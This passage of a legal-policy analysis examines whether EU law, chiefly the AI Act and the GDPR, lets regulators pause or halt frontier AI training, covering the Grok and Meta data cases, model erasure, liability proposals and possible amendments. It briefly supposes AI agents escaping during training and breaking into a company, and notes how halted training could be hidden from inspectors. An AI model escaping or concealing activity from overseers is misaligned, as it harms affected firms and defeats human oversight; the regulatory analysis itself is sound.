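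Slaughter and May expect the Act to delay or prevent some releases in Europe. They also expect some companies to change their models worldwide, partly because running a separate version for each region takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic has announced a watermark for generated text to comply with the Act. This is some evidence that access to the EU market can change what an American laboratory builds, but adding a watermark is a far smaller burden than stopping a training run for three months.

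### When Washington objects

The company's own government may limit its choices. If the Commission's powers had already applied in June 2026 and the AI Office had asked to evaluate Mythos 5, Anthropic could not have let most of the office's staff test the model without breaking US law, because they were foreign nationals under the American order. The Commission could have opened proceedings over the refusal, but it would have found it hard to defend a large fine for obeying an export control.

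The American order also took effect much faster than the Commission's procedures would have. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was switching off both models. But even this order concerned access and did not require Anthropic to stop training.

The Commission seems willing to confront American companies. It has fined them billions of euros under other laws. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and President Donald Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. During the dispute over Mythos, Regnier insisted that the EU had laws to deal with such risks. Since then the Commission has questioned Anthropic and OpenAI about their security incidents.

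There is also good evidence that the EU is reluctant to enforce the Act against American companies. An anonymous EU official told AFP that the EU may hesitate to use its full powers against them because Europe depends on US technology, and admitted that it could again have trouble getting access to a new model. This is one person's view, but it deserves some weight because officials rarely say such things about their own employer. Benifei, the Parliament negotiator, told AFP that the AI Office, which has around 125 staff, needs political backing and operational independence as well as more people.

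The airline case is a discouraging precedent. The United States, China and other countries objected to the emissions scheme, and less than a year after winning in court, the Commission proposed suspending it for intercontinental flights. A request to halt an American training run would probably provoke a stronger reaction, because Washington treats AI as a matter of national security.

The Commission would therefore be more likely to start by asking for better isolation or monitoring, which an American company could accept without falling far behind. It might ask for a halt after a serious attack in Europe, particularly if the US government was also worried about the model. Without American support, the Commission would have to be willing to lose access to the model, and perhaps to the company's other products.

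## Grok and Meta AI: training limited under data protection law

An EU regulator restricted an American company's AI training almost two years before the Commission could enforce the AI Act against model providers. In August 2024, Ireland's data protection authority took the social network X to court for using Europeans' posts to train the Grok models, and X agreed to stop using some of those posts. Two months earlier, Meta had postponed similar training after the same authority objected.

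The authority relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Under the GDPR, an authority can stop a company from training on data it has no right to use, even if nobody outside the company will ever see the model, but the authority can't stop training just because the model is dangerous. Neither X nor Meta had to stop developing its models.

### Processing and products

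The AI Act mostly regulates products, so applying it to a training run requires a link to the EU market. The GDPR regulates "processing", which Article 4(2) defines as any operation on personal data, including collecting, storing and using it. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person. A company that copies a named person's public posts into a training set is therefore processing personal data, perhaps months before it has a model to sell.

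The company needs a legal basis for this. Developers usually rely on their "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f), which involves a three-step test. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, applies this test to AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). First, the company's interest must be lawful, clearly defined and real. Second, the processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the same aim. Third, the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

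If the processing is unlawful, the national authority can use Article 58(2)(f) to limit it temporarily or permanently, or to ban it. Italy's authority used this power in March 2023 to temporarily bar OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, but not anyone else's. OpenAI blocked Italians from ChatGPT for about a month, until it had added privacy notices and a way to object to training.

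The AI Act leaves in place the powers to limit training under data protection law. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not cover development before release, but companies must still follow other EU law during that work.

| | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Any processing of personal data | Models on the EU market (disputed for models in training) |
| Who acts | National data protection authority | European Commission |
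| Reason for acting | Unlawful use of personal data | Mainly systemic risk or a breach of the provider's duties |
| Measure | Order to limit or stop processing | Request to comply, reduce risks or restrict the model's availability |
| Maximum fine for refusing | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €800 million for defying a data protection order, compared with €600 million for refusing a request under the AI Act. The more important difference is that Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR expressly lets data protection authorities ban an activity inside a company, whereas the Commission would have to argue that the AI Act's "mitigation measures" include such a ban.

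### X's promise to the High Court

X had been training Grok on public posts from users in the EU and the wider European Economic Area (EEA). Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked X to stop using the posts or to delay the next version of Grok. X refused, according to the court report in The Journal (2024).

The authority applied to the High Court in Dublin under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it seek an order suspending, restricting or prohibiting processing when people's rights need urgent protection. This was the first time any lead authority (the regulator that supervises a company's processing across the EU) had taken such a step.

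The Journal reports that the authority asked the court to suspend, restrict or prohibit X's use of users' personal data to develop, train or refine any AI system. X denied breaking the law, called the requested orders "draconian", and argued that they would prevent it from running its platform in Europe.

On 8 August 2024, X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August (Data Protection Commission, *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*, 2024). The judge, Leonie Reynolds, accepted that the case was urgent. She noted that X had not introduced extra safeguards until months after the processing began, and had not given them to all users at once (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

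X made its promise permanent on 4 September, and the court struck out the case. X's lawyer said the company had already deleted the data. The court never decided whether X had broken the GDPR, so the case shows more about what an authority can obtain through pressure than about what the law requires. Because X gave its promise to a court, breaking it would be contempt, whereas a model provider that breaks a binding commitment under the AI Act might not be fined.

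The promise covered less than three months of posts. It did not stop X from using other data or require anyone to delete or retrain a model already trained on those posts. The judge had understood that X was already using them for training. The case also did not delay Grok-2. xAI, which develops Grok, released a test version on 13 August, five days after X agreed to the suspension.

The dispute over Europeans' posts continued in April 2025, when the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used publicly accessible posts to train the Grok models. Although xAI develops Grok, the inquiry concerns X's Irish company because that company controlled the posts. Under the AI Act, the European Commission would have to pursue the model's provider instead.

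In February 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a second inquiry, into sexualised images that people apparently created with Grok. It concerns what users did with the finished model rather than how xAI trained it.

### Meta's eleven-month delay

Meta delayed its training without any court order. In March 2024 it told the Irish authority it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram, and it later gave 26 June as the start date. On 6 June noyb, an Austrian privacy group, said it had complained to authorities in 11 countries and asked them to stop Meta through an urgent procedure under Article 66 of the GDPR (Pesch 2025, *AI hot mess*).

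The Irish Data Protection Commission also raised concerns, and Meta postponed its plans before it had begun to train on the posts. The commission's statement of 14 June, *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), attributed the delay to "intensive engagement" with the company.

Meta continued to develop its models with other data. It released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, during the pause. By Meta's figure, the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Most of that training had probably finished before June, so Llama 4 is better evidence that the pause did not delay Meta's development work overall.

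Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Pauses European GenAI Development Over Privacy Concerns* reported that Meta could not launch its AI assistant in Europe because it had paused its plans to train on Europeans' posts. Meta eventually launched the assistant there in March 2025, two months before that training began.

Meta revised its plans after the EDPB issued its opinion in December 2024. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the company gave users more notice and an easier way to object. It also updated its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering the training data and the model's outputs. The DPC did not prohibit the training, but it required Meta to report on how well these measures worked and expected the report in October 2025.

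A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, tried to stop Meta's training before it began. On 12 May 2025 it asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach or up to six months' detention for Meta's legal representatives. It is less clear whether a consumer organisation could seek an injunction to enforce the AI Act's duties for models. Article 110 brings the Act under the EU's directive on representative actions, which lets such organisations seek injunctions, but Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce those duties.

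The court refused on 23 May. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training and probably had no equally suitable alternative to the posts. It also gave weight to the posts already being public and to users' ability to object or make them private. The court doubted that people who had posted before 26 June 2024 could have expected their posts to train AI, but it considered the right to object sufficient protection.

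The judges also cited the AI Act in Meta's favour. They weighed Meta's interest in training against users' privacy, and took into account the goal in the Act's preamble of making Europe a leader in trustworthy AI. The Act therefore helped Meta train its model in the only case here that a court decided on the merits, though only provisionally.

Meta began training on the posts on 27 May 2025, eleven months later than originally planned. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) told users in a notice, *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), that they could still object at any time.

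Pesch, a law professor, thinks the Cologne court was too lenient. She argues that it relied on informal statements by a Meta manager and gave too much weight to the Irish authority's one-page statement, published the night before the hearing. Her account of the six-hour hearing comes partly from two people who attended, one of them on the consumer organisation's side. Both told her that the court's decision reversed the view it had expressed at the hearing.

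Hamburg's authority had announced at the hearing that it would start an urgent procedure against Meta, according to Pesch. It dropped the plan after the ruling. The other German authorities agreed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* entry on the decision. In August 2025 another German court, in Schleswig-Holstein, rejected an application by a Dutch foundation because the matter was no longer urgent enough.

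The Cologne ruling is final only for the urgent proceedings, and heise online's *Urgent decision* notes that the parties could still bring a full case. Pesch's sources said the Irish authority planned to open proceedings over possible infringements no earlier than October 2025. It is unclear whether the authority has done so.

### Deleting the model

Once a model has learned from unlawful data, stopping further use of it may not be enough. The Irish authority asked the EDPB for an opinion on this and related questions on 4 September 2024, the day the Grok case ended. In its answer of 17 December, the EDPB listed measures that authorities may take against unlawful training, including a fine, a temporary limit on processing and an order to erase the unlawful part of a dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, an authority may, depending on the facts, order the company to erase the whole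 dataset, the model, or both.

Erasing a model is more drastic than anything the Commission can request under the AI Act, because the company would lose the weights.

The measure must be proportionate, and authorities may consider whether retraining would fix the problem. The cost of retraining would depend on when the unlawful data entered the model. If a company used the posts only during three weeks of post-training, it could go back to the version saved before then and repeat those weeks without them. If it used them from the start of pre-training, it would have no saved version trained without them and might have to repeat the entire run.

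The outcome also depends on whether the model still contains personal data. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of getting someone's data out of it, whether through ordinary queries or deliberate extraction. Authorities have to assess this case by case. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier infringement should not prevent the company from using it. The authority could still penalise the company for the original training.

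Developers may find the test hard to pass. Pesch cites research in which people extracted training data from GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude. Hamburg's authority argued in 2024 that language models do not contain personal data, but it abandoned that view during the Cologne hearing, according to her sources.

The EDPB's opinion does not bind courts, and neither the Grok case nor the Meta AI case led to an order to erase a model. Erasing a leading model would be so expensive that the company would almost certainly challenge the order.

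### When the model is dangerous but the data are lawful

Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens (short fragments of text), of which 150 billion come from posts by Europeans. If an authority bans the use of those posts, the company loses 1% of its training data:

150 billion ÷ 15 trillion = 0.01

It can remove them and continue training. This might make the model slightly worse at Dutch slang, but probably no worse at finding security flaws.

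A ban on training with any personal data would have a much larger effect. Almost every large pre-training dataset contains names and other personal details, because they appear all over the internet and companies cannot reliably remove them all. An authority that found this use unlawful and accepted no safeguards could effectively stop pre-training. In theory, this is probably the closest EU law comes to a clear power to halt pre-training.

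The Cologne ruling suggests that courts would resist such a ban. The GDPR places extra restrictions on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, and the judges accepted that Meta's dataset would contain some. They thought that applying those restrictions literally would make training generative AI on large datasets impossible. To avoid this, they held that if a company does not specifically seek sensitive data about third parties, the restrictions apply to that data only once the person concerned asks for its removal. The Court of Justice might disagree, but it would face the same practical problem.

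The GDPR is even less useful against some of the training that worries the Commission most. Engineers who use reinforcement learning to teach a model to break into computers can build the exercises around invented companies and employees, so the exercises may contain hardly any real people's data for an authority to object to.

A lawyer could argue that the model contains personal data, so any further training of it counts as processing. If the original pre-training was unlawful, the authority might be able to ban reinforcement learning on the resulting model too. But it would need to justify the ban by the misuse of data. If its real aim was to prevent cyberattacks, a court would probably annul the ban because the authority had used its power for the wrong purpose.

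An escape could itself be a data protection matter. If agents broke into a Dutch company during training and copied its customers' files, the authority could investigate whether the developer was responsible for processing that data and perhaps order the developer to prevent a repeat. This argument is fairly speculative, and the authority would again be acting only after the harm.

The Commission could not have a data protection authority stop a training run on its behalf, because the GDPR requires these authorities to be completely independent. The EDPB notes that measures under the GDPR do not prevent other authorities from acting under the AI Act. Each authority would need its own legal grounds.

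### Whose data, and which company

Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to processing in the context of the activities of a company's EU establishment, even if the chips are elsewhere. It also applies to companies without an EU establishment if they process the data of people in the EU while offering them goods or services or monitoring their behaviour there. X and Meta both have Irish companies responsible for European users' data, so the Irish authority had an obvious company to pursue.

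If a Californian laboratory had no European office or customers and trained its model only on computer code and posts by Americans, the GDPR would probably not apply to that training, however dangerous the model was.

Even where the GDPR applies, an authority may struggle to enforce it against a company with no presence in Europe. France's data protection authority ordered Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, to stop collecting photographs of people in France and to delete those it had. It fined the company €20 million in 2022 and demanded another €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied with the order.

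### A proposal to make training easier

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to make AI training easier. The proposal would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interests for developing and operating AI, provided that people's rights do not outweigh those interests. Companies would have to adopt safeguards and give people an unconditional right to object. The proposal would also allow some sensitive data to remain in a training set despite a company's efforts to keep them out.

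The Commission's GDPR proposal is separate from the one that became the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, so the adoption of that amendment did not bring these changes into force. It is unconfirmed whether Parliament and the Council have adopted the GDPR proposal. As proposed, it would keep authorities' power to ban processing under Article 58(2)(f) but make it harder for them to show that ordinary AI training was unlawful.

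## Proposals to bring development under the Act

In 2026, politicians and campaigners made several proposals for dealing with AI models that cause harm before release, mostly compensation for victims, stricter enforcement of the existing rules or a voluntary slowdown. None of these proposals would give the Commission a clear power to stop a training run. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to create that power, and the Commission does not appear to have proposed such an amendment by the end of November.

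### A liability law that covers development

In September 2026, four members of the European Parliament proposed a new AI Liability Act, according to Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI*. The four, Brando Benifei, Axel Voss, Kim van Sparrentak and Michael McNamara, warned that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Their proposal would let people and businesses claim compensation from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, even for harm that nobody had foreseen.

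The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei soon asked the Commission to revive it, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but national governments had been reluctant (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

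*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Van Sparrentak wants the new law to cover testing and development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Liability would give companies a reason to train more carefully, but often not a strong enough reason to stop. Suppose a training run has a 2% chance of an escape that causes €5 billion of damage. If the company had to pay for all of it, its expected cost would be:

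2% × €5 billion = €100 million

It would make financial sense for the company to spend €30 million on isolation that removes most of this risk, but not to pause for three months at a cost of €1 billion.

Benifei also told Soares in September that the Commission already has the legal powers it needs. This is consistent with his complaint about liability, which is mainly that fines punish companies without compensating victims. He spoke of models "placed on the EU market", so his confidence may not extend to unreleased ones.

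The Commission says it has everything it needs, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the rules "fully fit for purpose" in The New Indian Express. When 30 members of Parliament from six political groups asked for updated legislation in the spring, after Anthropic announced Mythos, the Commission pointed to its coming powers, according to tportal's *Europa opet nije za stolom i zaostaje*.

Others focus on how the Commission uses its powers. In an interview by Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Voss criticises the Commission's enforcement of the Act, including against companies that do too little to avoid losing control of their models. She also mentions scientific advisers who want stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use in Europe.

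### The November open letter

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain were behind the November open letter. The AI researcher Stuart Russell also signed it, as did two members of Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper. They addressed it to the European Council, where heads of state and government set the EU's political direction but do not pass laws.

According to Uuk, the signatories argued that models such as Mythos had made systemic risk much more serious in 2026. They asked for full enforcement of the existing rules and for an international Technology Stability Board, an idea from Canada.

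Their request for capacity to verify providers' claims also matters for any halt to training, because the Commission cannot check whether a company has stopped training if it cannot check how much computation the company has used. New staff and equipment for this would need money but no amendment to the Act, since the Commission can already demand records and access to models that the Act covers.

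### Von der Leyen's talks on pacing

In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the main laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development the week before, with support from Altman and Elon Musk. Von der Leyen was particularly worried about models that help build more capable versions of themselves. She also announced joint work with Canada, the UK and others on evaluation, verification and early warning, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026).

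It is unconfirmed whether the talks have taken place. They would be voluntary, and a company's promise to pause would be binding only if it were made as a formal commitment under Article 93(3) of the AI Act.

The Commission, which enforces EU competition law, could also help by telling laboratories what kind of agreement to slow down together it would accept. Such an agreement may break Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which is unrelated to Article 101 of the AI Act. The TFEU article prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including by limiting "technical development". The treaty allows exceptions for agreements whose benefits reach consumers, and a joint pause to repair unsafe training environments might qualify. Von der Leyen has not said that she meant such guidance, but it would be a useful result of the talks.

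### What the Commission could change by itself

The quickest option is to revise the Guidelines. The Commission could explain when it would treat a pause as a "mitigation measure", for example if agents keep escaping during training and better isolation has failed. This would give companies more warning and might help in a dispute over a model already on sale.

But revised Guidelines would still only be the Commission's interpretation, and they would limit the Commission more than the companies. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its own published rules without good reason. If the Commission promised in the Guidelines to request pauses only after milder measures had failed, a company could hold it to that.

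A revised Code of Practice could commit signatories to pause for, say, 14 days whenever the AI Office raises a documented concern. Signatories now promise to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, so the change would fix the problem that companies judge their own risks. However, companies would have to agree to it, and those most likely to need a pause might refuse to sign.

The Commission can also change some technical parts of the Act through delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51(3) lets it change the compute threshold for systemic risk, and Article 53(6) lets it update the lists of information that providers must document. If it lowered the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 operations, a company that used 10^26 operations evenly over a hundred days would cross it on day one instead of day ten. It could also lengthen the documentation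 lists to require records of escapes during training.

These changes would affect which models count as posing systemic risk and what the Commission learns about them, but they could not change Article 2(8). Under Article 290 TFEU, delegated acts may change only "non-essential" elements of a law, and whether the Act covers development at all is clearly essential.

### What an amendment would have to change

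A clear power over training would therefore need an amendment by Parliament and the Council. These are the main provisions they would have to change:

| Provision of the AI Act | Possible change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a) | Cover companies that train models with systemic risk for the EU market | Links the Act to a model before release |
| Article 2(8) | End the exclusion for these models when the large pre-training run starts | Keeps small experiments outside the Act |
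| Articles 3(3) and 3(63) | Include developers that have not released a model, and models still in training | Gives the duties someone and something to apply to |
| Article 55(1)(b) | Start the duty to mitigate risks with the large pre-training run | Turns the Guidelines' interpretation into law |
| Article 92 | Expressly allow tests of unfinished versions | Lets the AI Office gather evidence during training |
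| Article 93(1) | Add temporary suspension of training | Creates the power to halt |
| Article 101 | Add daily penalties and fines for breaking binding commitments | Makes it more expensive to continue |

For a model already on the market, the change to Article 93(1) might be enough by itself. The amendment could allow the Commission to suspend training for 30 days, renewable once, if the training causes a serious risk and milder measures would not work. The Commission would then no longer have to argue about the meaning of "mitigation".

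To cover a new model, Parliament and the Council would also have to change the Act's scope provisions and definitions. If they amended only Article 93, the company could reply that the Act did not yet apply to it. Amending only Article 2(8) might still leave the company outside the definition of "provider" in Article 3(3), which depends partly on what a company places on the market.

A model the company never intends to sell would need a different link to the EU, such as training on chips in the EU or use by staff there. Parliament and the Council could settle whether staff use counts by extending "putting into service" to models.

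A training run could still end before the AI Office finished its evaluation. The amendment could therefore allow a short emergency suspension based on preliminary evidence, followed by a full evaluation. Putting this power in the Act itself would be safer than relying on the disputed interim measures in the Commission's implementing regulation.

Proposing an amendment also carries a legal risk for the Commission. If it asked for a power to suspend training, a company already in a dispute with it would cite the request as evidence that the current Act contains no such power. The Commission could reply that it only wanted to clarify the law. Even so, the risk may be one reason it keeps insisting that the existing rules are sufficient.

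### Whether Article 114 would support it

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 TFEU, the internal-market article. Under *Tobacco Advertising*, a law based on that article must genuinely improve how the internal market works. But it can also protect public safety, and Article 114(3) requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection when it proposes such a law.

The best precedent for a power to halt training is probably *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). The UK challenged a law that allowed the EU's financial markets authority to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in emergencies. The Court accepted Article 114 as the legal basis, although the law let an EU body prohibit an activity directly. The Court relied partly on the need to avoid different national responses and noted that the law set conditions for using the power.

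A suspension power could follow the same pattern. Without it, France might halt a training run that Ireland would allow, and companies would face different rules in each country. The legislature doesn't have to wait for this to happen. In *Vodafone* (2010), a case about mobile roaming charges, the Court accepted that the EU could act because national rules were likely to diverge. The Commission would still need some evidence that governments were planning such rules.

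Short sellers were already trading on European markets, whereas a model in training has no customers. Article 114 would therefore probably support a power to suspend models on sale, and is fairly likely to support one for models that a company is preparing for the EU market. It looks like a weak basis for suspending a model trained in Texas that the company will never offer in Europe. The EU might then need Article 352 TFEU, which fills gaps in its powers but requires the member states to agree unanimously.

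Parliament and the Council could avoid some of these difficulties by making sale conditional on good conduct during training. A company that refused to suspend a dangerous run could not sell the resulting model in the EU. This would fit Article 114 better and also affect companies that train abroad, but it would not stop a company willing to give up European sales.

### The case against extending the Act

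Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research, and Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business. The EU may limit these rights only in ways that are clear and proportionate. Requiring permission for every experiment would probably fail this test. A short suspension of a training run above 10^25 operations is much easier to defend, because few universities can afford to spend tens of millions of euros on a single model. Officials could still stop a run that would have taught researchers how to prevent future escapes.

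Arba Kokalari, the Swedish conservative who helped lead Parliament's work on the 2026 amendment, opposes more regulation because European developers are already behind their American and Chinese competitors. In the October debate, she argued that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape global rules. Her argument is a fairly strong objection to a suspension power, because the Commission could enforce a suspension most easily against companies with staff and data centres in Europe. Mistral might have to stop while an American competitor paid a fine and continued.

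According to Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, Von der Leyen believes Europe can gain the most from AI without developing the most advanced models. But she also wants more computing power in the EU and fewer burdens on business. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, she said 12 simplification proposals were cutting administrative costs by about €17 billion a year. A new power to halt training would fit awkwardly into that programme.

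A law that applied only to training inside the EU would also be easy to avoid, because a European laboratory can rent chips in the United States without moving its engineers. Making the rules depend on sales in the EU would reduce this problem. An international agreement would reduce it further, and several members of Parliament have suggested one. Voss wants inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky wants an "AI restraint treaty" that includes the United States and China. Both proposals would need US support, and von der Leyen said after the US midterm elections that working with Congress on global rules would take time.

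Even if a company agreed to stop training a model, the Commission would struggle to verify that it had. Electricity use is weak evidence, because the same chips can serve customers or train another model. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to recognise from outside, since much of the computation is the model attempting tasks, which looks similar to ordinary use. The company could also copy the weights to another data centre and resume training there.

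Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College raised a related problem with Soares: a provider can say that it has shut down one model and switched to another. To check this, an inspector would need to compare saved versions of the weights, chip records and the company's training logs, preferably over several weeks. An amendment could give the AI Office inspection powers over models similar to those it has over systems, but it could not give the Office the right to enter a data centre in Texas.

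These objections are stronger against a general licensing system for AI development than against a rare, temporary suspension. But the verification problem affects both, and a suspension that nobody can verify would mainly burden the companies that obey it.

### Legislative steps by December 2026

The July 2026 amendment left the Act's treatment of development unchanged. On 21 October, the day before the debate on liability, the Council agreed its position on the separate proposal to make it easier to train AI on personal data. The legislative work closest to completion would therefore remove limits on training.

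In November, Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and democracy by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The resolution calls for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution is not binding and does not amend the AI Act.

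Parliament usually cannot propose a law itself. Under Article 225 TFEU, a majority of its members (361 of 720) can ask the Commission to propose one. The Commission may refuse but must give reasons. The November vote exceeded 361, but on a much less contentious subject, and the October debate suggests that a request for new powers over AI companies would divide the centrist parties.

The July amendment entered into force about eight months after the Commission proposed it, which is quick for EU legislation. If the Commission proposed a power to suspend training in January 2027 and the legislature worked equally fast, the power would enter into force around September 2027.
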